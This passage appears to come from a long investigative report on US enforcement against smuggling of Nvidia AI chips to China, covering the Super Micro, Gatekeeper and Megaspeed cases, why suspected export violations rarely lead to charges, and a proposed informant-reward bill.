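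The $2.5 billion figure is the value of all the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. BIS describes the whole amount as the object of the conspiracy, but the Justice Department gives a value for diverted servers in only one period, alleging that at least $510 million worth went to China from late April to mid-May 2025. The total diverted may be much higher.

Prosecutors say the defendants also deceived inspectors by setting out thousands of non-working replica servers at the buyer's storage sites, some of them for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun helped stage replicas again in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce officer who came to inspect the servers. The real servers had already left, so the inspection was too late to keep them out of China, but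 surveillance cameras recorded the preparations and Sun's alleged lies became part of the case against him.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the terms of his agreement with prosecutors are not public, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Chang remains a fugitive.

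Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that it had moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The article survives as a repost on an internet forum, so the new trial date is uncertain. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still said that no court had established the allegations. That was true for Liaw and Chang, but Sun had already admitted his part.

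Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Tom's Hardware reports that the buyer was in Thailand and that the servers went on to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which denies receiving them. The American tally does not include Singapore's own investigation or Taiwan's indictment of nine people over the smuggling of a newer Nvidia chip.

### Orders that no one filled

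Prosecutors can charge a conspiracy even if the seller never ships a chip. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes how Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers from a California company in the names of Thai firms. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. He signed a statement that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

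The supplier became suspicious when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to an email about a compliance review. It noticed that Zheng's company was in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the email. The chip maker then tried but failed to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand. The sale fell through, and so did a second order for 500 servers in April 2024.

Prosecutors have the defendants' messages as evidence that they knew the sales were illegal. Kelly drafted a note to possible partners that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng told him to remove the mention because it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. He also allegedly wrote that no one could use their discussions as evidence.

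Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us" and said this showed that its checks work well. The checks did work in this case, but prosecutors allege that restricted chips were exported in the other five, so one refusal is limited evidence about the checks in general. CRN linked the servers in the Zheng case to Super Micro too, but the defendants and charges are separate from those in Liaw's case.

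### How much hardware, and who noticed

The departments describe the six investigations as covering "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The total reaches billions only with the Super Micro case, since the values given in the other five come to roughly $700 million, including the $170 million order that nobody filled. Counting only what prosecutors specifically allege the defendants diverted, exported or tried to export, the total for all six is about $1 billion: $510 million in the Super Micro case, more than $300 million in Lui's, $160 million in Gatekeeper and tens of millions in the ALX case. The Florida chips would add little. The $1 billion total is a minimum because the Super Micro figure covers only a few weeks.

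Prosecutors rarely reveal what first made them suspicious, because that may expose an informant or an intelligence source, but the charging papers offer partial clues. A supplier's questions stopped Zheng's order, though no public record shows that the supplier reported it. Officials detained equipment in Gatekeeper and disrupted two shipments in the Florida case, so physical interception sometimes works. But in those cases, too, they may have known what to look for before the goods reached the port.

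In five of the six cases, the chips moved, or were meant to move, through Southeast Asia. All six involved an American seller, so investigators could obtain emails and bank records with a US warrant. None involved a foreign distributor buying chips in Taiwan and reselling them in Malaysia, which would leave far fewer of these records in the United States. Smugglers may seldom trade that way, but more likely US investigators seldom get enough evidence to charge those who do.

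### Pleas and sentences so far

Of the 17 defendants, Hsu, Hao Global, Sun and probably one of the ALX defendants have pleaded guilty. Several others may have done so without attracting much coverage. No jury is known to have heard the evidence in any of the six cases.

The only known sentence, a year and a day, is far below the 20-year maximum for violating the Export Control Reform Act. The maximum is a poor predictor of actual sentences because judges also consider the defendant's role, record and cooperation. They may treat the organiser of a billion-dollar scheme very differently from a small reseller. Hsu's sentence would be a better early guide to sentences in large cases, but its length is unconfirmed.

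### Prosecutions before 2025

No yearly totals of semiconductor prosecutions before 2025 have surfaced, so a comparison has to rely on individual cases. Prosecutors were pursuing chip exports to China well before the AI controls. Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer in Los Angeles, obtained chips with military uses that went to China without the required export filing. A jury convicted him in 2019 after a seven-week trial, and the judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Engineer Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Prison*. His associate Kiet Mai pleaded guilty to smuggling and received 18 months' probation, the Justice Department reported.

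Prosecutors also brought the Lin Chen case before 2025, under the previous administration. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme* announced her arrest over a chip-making machine intended for a prohibited Chinese company. She received a four-month sentence in February 2025, in the new administration's first weeks.

Hsu's plea, which may have been the first conviction for smuggling AI chips, came three years after the main controls took effect. The increase from none to at least three in the following year is real, but part of it reflects the time investigators need to build a case under a new rule. All six schemes allegedly began before January 2025, and the conduct described in two of them, Zheng's and Lui's, seems to have ended by then too. The tally counts each case under the administration that brought the charges, but the public record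 doesn't show which administration opened most of the investigations.

AI chip cases also account for little of the overall rise in BIS's indictments. Ten of the 17 defendants faced charges by the end of 2025. Even if BIS counted all ten among its 162 indictments and had no such cases in 2024, they would make up only 10 of the 50 additional indictments, so at least 40 must have come from cases about other goods.

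## Why suspected violations rarely become criminal charges

Most suspected export violations end without a criminal charge. BIS agents have roughly 3,450 open cases, and the bureau counted 162 indictments in 2025, or one for every 21 cases. This ratio is only a rough guide to the odds of a charge, because charges often come years after an agent opens a case, and the figures cover all controlled goods, not just chips. Prosecutors had brought charges in six chip investigations by mid-November 2026. A CBS News source described 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia. If those include all six, between one in eight and one in ten had led to charges.

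### From lead to charge

A suspicion usually begins as a lead, such as a failed end-use check, an odd export filing or a call from a competitor. An agent then decides whether to open an investigation. BIS's FY2026 budget request lists 19 leads per agent, which would come to about 2,850 for 150 agents. Some leads come to nothing because the goods did not need a licence or the exporter had one, and others probably wait for an agent to take them up.

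BIS's software makes it easy to miss connections between cases. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the case-file system in August 2024 and found that it did not accept Excel spreadsheets and could not search for words inside a document, so agents had to open files one by one. If two agents in different cities each had an invoice from the same Malaysian freight company, a search for the company's name might not lead either agent to the other's invoice. BIS officials said modernising the bureau's systems would cost about $100 million.

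Once an investigation is open, the agent collects invoices and emails, asks BIS engineers whether the product needed a licence, and interviews the seller. The agent may then close the file, send a warning letter, ask BIS's lawyers to bring an administrative case, or refer the matter to a federal prosecutor. A referral can be informal. Agents need a prosecutor's help to get search warrants and grand jury subpoenas, so they may call one early, and a prosecutor who doesn't want the case can decline by phone.

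Under Justice Department guidelines, prosecutors should bring charges only if the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. They may also decline a case when a non-criminal penalty would be adequate. BIS can usually impose a fine or an export ban, so a prosecutor with doubts about a suspect's intent has an easy alternative to charges.

| Stage | Public figures for all controlled goods | Public figures for chips |
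|---|---|---|
| Leads | 19 per agent | None found |
| Open investigations | 23 per agent | 50 or 60 involving Nvidia products, according to one anonymous source |
| Referrals to prosecutors | Not in BIS's FY2025 enforcement summary | None found |
| Cases declined | No figure for BIS referrals found | None found |
| Charges | 162 indictments in 2025 | 17 defendants, January 2025 to mid-November 2026 |

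The Bureau of Industry and Security reports its total convictions, penalties, warning letters and seizures to Congress, but its summary omits referrals to prosecutors. US attorneys' offices record the matters that agencies refer to them and the ones they decline, and TRAC, a research centre that obtains federal enforcement records, compiles much of this data. Even complete data would be hard to use for chips, because the records classify matters by agency and legal charge, and the same smuggling charge can apply to rifles and servers.

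Some companies avoid charges by reporting themselves. If a company voluntarily discloses a potentially criminal export violation, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, the Justice Department's National Security Division will generally offer it a non-prosecution agreement, unless there are aggravating factors. The division can also decline to prosecute outright. After declining one case that BIS and the FBI had helped to investigate, it said this was only its second declination under the policy. That count covers only companies that came forward, so it doesn't measure how often prosecutors turn down cases that agents bring them.

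### What prosecutors must prove

To convict someone of violating the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the item was controlled, that the export needed a licence and had none, and that the defendant took part and did so wilfully. Attempting or conspiring to violate the Act is also a crime.

The Justice Department's (2025) complaint against Benlin Yuan in Operation Gatekeeper cites the list of controlled products, the rule that requires a licence for some of them, the general ban on exporting without a required licence, and the Act's provisions on conspiracy and criminal penalties.

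Prosecutors can usually use documents and testimony to prove that the goods were controlled and had no licence. An engineer can testify about a chip's performance, and a licensing officer can confirm that BIS never issued a licence. Wilfulness, or knowing that the conduct was unlawful, is harder to prove because it depends on what the defendant was thinking, though courts generally do not require prosecutors to show that the defendant knew which regulation he was breaking.

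Prosecutors therefore look for behaviour that an honest mistake about the licensing rules would not explain. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) says the Gatekeeper defendants allegedly put an invented brand on Nvidia chips and classified them as generic computer parts. According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse attach "SANDKYAN" labels. One worker said that Fanyue Gong had sent the instructions through an encrypted group chat and that the pay was in cash.

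Prosecutors can also bring charges under laws other than the Export Control Reform Act. The Justice Department (2025), for example, charged Gong with conspiracy and smuggling instead. But the smuggling law applies to anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" exports goods illegally, so prosecutors still have to prove the defendant's state of mind, and changing the charge doesn't help if they have no evidence of intent.

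### How a careless sale can lead to a fine but not a conviction

BIS has an easier task in its own cases than a prosecutor does, because it does not have to prove intent and has to meet a lower standard of proof. However, it told the Senate subcommittee that it would probably seek a higher penalty for a "knowing" violation. Its regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of them.

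Suppose that in March 2026 a distributor in Ohio sold forty AI servers for $12 million to a trading company in Malaysia. The ownership rule required a licence because the buyer belonged to a company in Shenzhen, although the destination alone did not yet require one for advanced chips. The buyer was four months old, turned down free installation and warranty support, paid from an account in Hong Kong, and left the line for its parent company blank on the order form. The salesman thought the blank line was odd, but he wanted his commission and sent the servers without asking about it.

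BIS could fine the distributor up to $24 million by showing that the servers were controlled, that the buyer had a Chinese parent and that there was no licence. It could also allege a knowing violation, because the salesman saw several warning signs and ignored them.

A prosecutor would have much more trouble. The salesman could testify that he thought only the destination mattered and had checked that Malaysia was not on the list. If the jury thought he might honestly have believed this, it would have to acquit him, even though he was wrong about the law. The distributor's compliance manager understood the ownership rule but never saw the order form. Nobody at the company both knew the rule and had seen the warning signs.

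Criminal law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor would have to show that the salesman believed the buyer was probably Chinese-owned and took steps to avoid finding out. Not asking, even for a selfish reason, might not be enough. The case would be much stronger if he had emailed the buyer to say, "Leave the parent company off, or we'll need a licence," because the message would show that he knew the rule and was helping the buyer get round it. Agents are keen to search phones because they may contain messages like this.

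The remote-access rule also creates a presumption of knowledge when a data centre's operator will not say who its customers are, but a judge in a criminal trial cannot tell the jury to presume that the exporter acted wilfully.

The Senate subcommittee's staff concluded in 2024 that BIS did not bring enough "knowing" charges even in its own cases. They wanted BIS to bring one whenever a company failed to investigate strong signs of diversion and a violation followed. They also criticised BIS for letting companies design their own compliance programmes, only four of which it reviewed at semiconductor-related companies from FY2022 to May 2024. If BIS required every exporter of AI servers to record the buyer's parent company, the Ohio salesman would have broken a simple, written rule by accepting a blank line, and his ignorance would be harder to believe.

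### Evidence and suspects abroad

CyberScoop reported that the money from China in Operation Gatekeeper passed through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. A US subpoena has little force against a Malaysian bank with no American branch. Prosecutors can ask the Malaysian government to obtain the records, but this can take many months, and they then need someone to confirm that the records are genuine. Witnesses abroad may refuse to come to the trial, and prosecutors usually cannot read out their statements instead, because defendants have the right to question the witnesses against them.

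Shell companies make it harder to tell who was behind a payment. The Wire China followed some of the money in Gatekeeper. According to court documents, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Alan Hao Hsu's firm, Hao Global, on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 H100 and H200 chips. One of Fortune Global's suppliers described it in regulatory filings as a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. After The Wire China contacted Shengda, Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English site went offline. The matching sums are good evidence of where the deposit came from, but to charge someone at Fortune Global or Shengda, prosecutors would also need to show who ordered the payment and what that person knew about the chips.

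Even with enough evidence for a charge, prosecutors may be unable to bring the suspect to court. China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Countries that have one often extradite only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law, and exporting without a US licence may not be. A charge of forging documents is a safer basis for an extradition request. Extradition has long been a problem in these cases, and the Justice Department's bulletin on them, *Export Control Laws*, opens with an article about it.

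Two recent cases outside chip controls show how long it can take to prosecute Chinese companies. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026), prosecutors first charged Huawei in early 2019, and a jury convicted it in November 2026 on 10 of 12 counts, over trade secrets, bank fraud and business in countries under US sanctions. No individual was on trial. Prosecutors had dropped their case against Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in a deal that let her return to China in 2021. The Justice Department permanently dropped its charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, in July 2026 (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, 2026).

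Prosecutors may still charge a suspect they do not expect to catch, since an arrest warrant makes travel risky for the suspect. But busy agents have good reason to spend their time on people they can arrest.

Classified evidence can be hard to use in court. An intercepted call might be the best proof that a server reached a Chinese military laboratory, but playing it in court could reveal how the government intercepted it. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve a summary in place of the original. If no summary would be fair to the defendant and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charge. Agents can try to prove the same facts with unclassified records, such as a freight company's invoices. If they cannot, BIS may still be able to put the buyer on the Entity List, because that does not require a jury verdict.

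### Does the H200 decision weaken prosecutions?

In affidavits for the Gatekeeper case, BIS investigators called the H100 and H200 some of the most sensitive technologies under US export law. Defence lawyers soon cited the contradiction between that description and President Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that lawyers for one of the two defendants awaiting trial wanted records of the president's dealings with Nvidia and China, arguing that these might prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material. He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the branch of government that prosecutes defendants. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case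 if prosecutors did not produce the material. The department argued that the material was privileged.

Hoyt withdrew his demand for White House records on 15 June. In one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, he accepted that prosecutors had met their disclosure duties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). No verdict has been reported since.

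Prosecutors answer that nobody had a licence to export these chips to China during the alleged scheme in 2025. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member, told CyberScoop that the department must enforce the law as it stood at the time. Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, defended his smuggling case by stressing disclosure, the licence and the identity of the buyer. The headline of FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* is only partly right that Trump approved the "same chips", because the 400 chips that allegedly reached China in the Tampa case were A100s, an older model.

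The prosecutors have the better legal argument, because an announcement in December 2025 cannot have affected what a smuggler believed that spring. The new policy also did not create an open market. In late February 2026, the head of Export Enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

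The policy can still make a trial harder to win. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages" about how important the controls are. A juror who hears that the president approved sales of the chip may wonder why anyone should go to prison for selling it. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a Commerce licensing officer as a witness to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time. She also thought the White House's close public direction of the department could keep complicating disclosure disputes.

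Exports made after the announcement may be harder to prosecute. Someone who sent H200s to China in January 2026 could say he had heard the president allow it and did not realise he still needed a licence. That defence would be weak if he had relabelled the boxes, but it might work for a reseller who had filed accurate papers.

Old exports can also be hard to prosecute when BIS's reading of a rule is open to dispute, as it is with remote access under the ownership rule. If an exporter's lawyers advised a narrower reading before BIS stated its own, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the exporter knew the deal was illegal.

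### Rewards for informants

An insider can supply the evidence of intent that invoices lack. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people for information about export violations. Under the Senate text, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, the process would work as follows:

1. An informant reports through a secure website or anonymously, including through a lawyer. People who are not US citizens can take part, but anyone on the Entity List or two other government blacklists cannot.
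2. Within 60 days, Commerce decides whether the report is credible. If so, it must open a formal investigation.
3. Commerce gives the informant an update at least every 90 days, although it can leave out anything that might harm the investigation.
4. If the information leads to a fine, Commerce may pay an award of between 10% and 30% of the amount it collects. The informant must have submitted the information under penalty of perjury and may have to reveal his identity to be paid.

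If a warehouse worker had reported the Ohio distributor and BIS had collected the full $24 million, the award under the bill would have been between $2.4 million and $7.2 million. An employer that punished an informant could have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. The bill would put the fines from these cases into a fund for the awards and the programme's running costs. After paying all outstanding awards, Commerce could spend money from the fund on other export enforcement.

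The bill would generally require people who work in compliance or internal audit to report the problem inside the company first and wait 120 days before they could claim an award, which is easily enough time for servers to reach China. It makes exceptions, for example if the informant reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation or that disclosure is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm", but has no similar exception for harm to national security.

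The bill is modelled on a Securities and Exchange Commission whistleblower programme that, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. IAPS, a think tank, expects the chip programme to pay for itself too. The comparison is more convincing for American distributors and manufacturers, which have money that BIS can collect, than for a shell company in Malaysia. An informant there could expose a huge smuggling operation and get nothing because BIS never collects the fine. A tip that led only to a prison sentence or forfeited chips would also earn nothing, because the award depends on a fine.

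The requirement to open an investigation could matter as much as the money. BIS managers can now choose not to investigate a credible lead. Under the bill they would have to investigate it, though they could still decide not to send it to prosecutors. BIS already has so many leads waiting that it might struggle to meet the 60-day deadline without more staff.

According to the National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, informants can already sue under the False Claims Act over fraud involving federal money, or report to a Justice Department pilot programme that covers export violations among other offences.

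The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, Senator Warner's office announced on 22 May 2026 in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The bill was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and no House vote has surfaced since. The House version would pay whistleblower awards only when the collected fine exceeded $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

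The reward bill may not pass as part of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) named three chip bills that the Senate had included in its version, and the reward bill was not one of them. If the House has not acted on the reward bill by the time a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

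### Difficulty, choice and detection

Public data do not show how many prosecutions are missing because cases were too hard to prove, because officials chose not to pursue them, or because nobody noticed the violations. The 50 or 60 Nvidia investigations give a rough upper limit for the first two groups. If prosecutors had brought charges in all of them, there would be eight to ten times as many charged investigations as the current six. The actual number of prosecutions lost for those two reasons is smaller, because some of the uncharged investigations must have involved innocent companies and others may still be open.

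When the buyer, the money and the witnesses are all abroad, the most likely explanation for the lack of charges is that the case is hard to build. That explanation is weaker when an American company ignored warning signs, because agents can search its offices and question its staff. A prosecutor may still find carelessness and no crime. But BIS can bring its own case for a knowing violation without proving wilfulness, so the shortage of "knowing" charges that the Senate subcommittee criticised looks more like a choice than a result of that difficulty.

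BIS may understandably hesitate to accuse chip companies of ignoring the law, because it depends on their voluntary cooperation. It told the subcommittee that this cooperation works better than detailed rules, and worried that the subcommittee's requests for records of its dealings with four chipmakers might discourage them from cooperating. Lutnick and Kessler have also been accused anonymously of obstructing chip inquiries, which would be more troubling if true. Lutnick's spokesman denies that Lutnick did so.

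The number of criminal cases is low probably more because violations go undetected than because cases are hard to bring or prosecutors choose not to bring them. Gatekeeper, one of the largest cases, involved just over 7,000 chips, about 5% of the number that CNAS estimates were smuggled to China in 2024. Senator Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each handled more than $100 million in transactions. Only three of the six charged cases allege that more than $100 million of hardware was exported or nearly exported. Even if those three cases involve networks among the eight, the other five networks have no public charges. Agents may be investigating those five in secret, but the eight don't include any networks that nobody has noticed.

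## How Commerce and Justice share cases: the Megaspeed investigation

The best-known chip investigation that has not led to charges concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Commerce opened the case in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead. BIS agents stopped work on it in late 2025, reportedly because prosecutors asked them to, and for about another year the US government placed no restrictions specific to the company.

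### How a case changes hands

The agency that finds a lead, whether BIS, HSI or the FBI, usually starts the case and can take it to a federal prosecutor. Its agents normally stay on the case and do much of the investigating, so BIS can keep working on a case after it goes to Justice.

However, BIS may want to cut off a suspicious buyer quickly, while prosecutors may prefer to watch the buyer until they can prove who knew what. Prosecutors may also ask BIS to delay a civil case, because a company fighting a fine can learn what evidence the government has. The civil and criminal cases can run at the same time, but BIS has good reason to agree to a delay because it relies on prosecutors for warrants and subpoenas.

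The overlap between agencies may give agents somewhere else to take their evidence when their own agency blocks them. A former law enforcement official told CBS News that the Super Micro case began at BIS, not the FBI, and that agents don't normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up". Another official said BIS opened cases on some high-volume chip exporters that "just went away". Lutnick's spokesman denies that the secretary interfered in any case.

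In February 2023, Justice and Commerce set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to make their cooperation routine. It put prosecutors in local teams with agents from BIS, the FBI and HSI, and Justice counted 14 cases from its first year. Its current status is unclear. The departments did not mention it when they listed their successes against chip smugglers in November 2026, but their agents still work together on such cases, so the departments may have dropped only the name.

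### Prosecutors and agents with other priorities

There is no known count of the Justice Department's export-control prosecutors. In March 2023 the department said it would add more than 25 prosecutors to its National Security Division for sanctions, export-control and similar cases, but the number it hired and kept is not public. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the division's Corporate Enforcement Unit and sent its staff back to their previous posts. They may have continued to work on export cases there, but the division lost a team whose main job was to pursue companies.

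The evidence that investigators moved to other work is stronger. Reuters reported in March 2025 that the administration had diverted thousands of federal agents, including some from HSI, to immigration enforcement. According to FBI figures that Senator Mark Warner released that October, nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on immigration. Neither source gives a separate figure for export investigators. Chip prosecutions rose in the same period, so the moves did not stop this work, though they may have slowed it.

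### From the first visit to the interview

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. By mid-2025 it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting. CBS News cites records that put its purchases at up to $13 billion.

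Megaspeed reportedly served Chinese customers, including Alibaba, which is not in itself illegal. A violation would require further facts, such as chips leaving for China or a Chinese company being behind the purchases. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, the ownership rule required a licence for every advanced chip it received, even in Malaysia. In October 2025 Sen. Tom Cotton's office described 7Road as owned by the Chinese government and asked Commerce about the case. Nvidia said its compliance team had found that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

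Commerce says it opened the investigation after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In September 2024, US officials visited a data centre of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and found some of the chips still in boxes. The officials suspected the chips might go on to China but had no firm evidence. Data centres often store servers for weeks or months before installing them, so chips in boxes are weak evidence by themselves.

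In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement that Commerce and the Justice Department issued on 17 November 2026. Including indirect sales matters because Nvidia's chips usually reach a data centre inside another company's servers, so Nvidia's invoices might not name the final buyer.

On 24 June 2025, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments call its chief executive. Singapore's police questioned her the same day and took her passport. They had been investigating Megaspeed since February over possible false declarations about servers. Singapore's home ministry said it first learned of American interest in the company from the check, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient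 evidence of offences*. The two governments had therefore spent at least four months investigating the same company without comparing what they knew. Commerce may have kept quiet to avoid a leak, but the police could have helped it trace the servers.

### What Nvidia's ban covered

The departments said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, explained why at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia had tried to check the hardware but "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to the Associated Press's *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). He also told the senators he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking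 Committee testimony*.

This account is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier statements. *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg investigation in The Business Times, reports that in November 2025 Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop doing business with Megaspeed and been told it did not. Around August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that the company had stopped because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. That publicity began in October 2025, four months after the ban.

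Megaspeed also kept receiving chips. Malaysian trade records show that in November 2025 it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, then the most advanced on the market, worth about $787 million. The chips may have come from orders placed before June, or from server makers that the ban did not bind. According to RedState (2026), Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. The departments addressed neither question in their statement.

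Nvidia's inspections had gaps too. The company told officials it had visited 12 facilities belonging to eight companies in three countries and that everything was in place. Bloomberg compared the figures Nvidia gave the government with trade records and found that Nvidia's figures left out 50,000 chips, worth billions of dollars. Nvidia then said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses but would not give a count. Two of the eight companies said they had none of Megaspeed's hardware. BIS therefore could not safely rely on Nvidia's inventory, though none of this proves that chips went to China.

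### Nvidia's contacts and the pause

In late summer 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the bureau had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. It had not, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Teter also asked BIS staff directly for a meeting. When they declined, he replied that he did not understand why, since Kessler had given him permission to talk to them. The staff forwarded his email to Kessler, who told them to continue handling the case according to the rules.

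Companies often talk to BIS agents about cases that affect them. But Teter's email alarmed the agents because it invoked their boss and they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case, according to a New York Times excerpt in Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*.

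A Commerce official said Kessler neither ordered the agents to share information nor told them to meet Nvidia. But Bloomberg's sources say that in the following weeks, BIS staff had to send every request for Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule that applied to no other company. The sources say staff also had orders not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in outside communications.

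Both accounts could be true, because an official can tell agents to follow the rules while still controlling their questions to the company that knows most about the sales. BIS responded that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book", which does not settle whether the approval rule existed. Nvidia said it consults officials to answer their questions, pass on information from the field and ask for guidance.

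Bloomberg's sources say that in late 2025 the Justice Department, which was already working with BIS on the case, asked BIS to pause its side of the investigation. The New York Times gave a similar account, adding that the pause followed discussions about Teter's email among Commerce officials and with other investigative agencies. RedState's *Singapore's Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce's Paused Chip Probe* (2026) says instead that Kessler stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened, which the other accounts do not support.

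In their joint statement, the departments neither confirmed nor denied the pause. They said only that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June visit. They gave no date, so the statement is consistent with either an ordinary handover in the summer or an abrupt one months later.

Prosecutors may have asked for the pause simply to protect a criminal case from a parallel civil one. They may also have wanted to get the evidence away from officials who were talking to Nvidia. If so, Nvidia's contacts would have caused the pause, but because prosecutors were guarding against its influence. According to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, the reported sequence does not show that Teter's outreach caused the transfer or that Nvidia received favourable treatment.

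The effect on BIS is clearer than the motive. Bloomberg's sources said that by November 2026 BIS had made no progress since the pause, even though it had enough evidence to act. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in a letter to Lutnick on 15 November that BIS had suspended its administrative investigation and imposed no interim export ban. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* describes the letter. Such a ban requires evidence of an imminent violation, and nobody outside the government can tell whether BIS had it.

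Congress is now questioning the people involved. Teter testified to two House committees behind closed doors on 2 December, a day after his chief executive, Jensen Huang, and lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

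### Why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List

On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that Commerce had not. "Commerce BIS has the pen," he added, telling reporters to ask BIS about its internal processes. Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China's access* reports his remarks.

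Under the regulations, officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury add companies to the list by majority vote. If Bessent is right, three of those five departments were in favour. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule that puts each listing into effect, and there is no public record of a vote on Megaspeed. Bessent may have meant that Commerce never brought the proposal to a vote, or that it did not publish the result.

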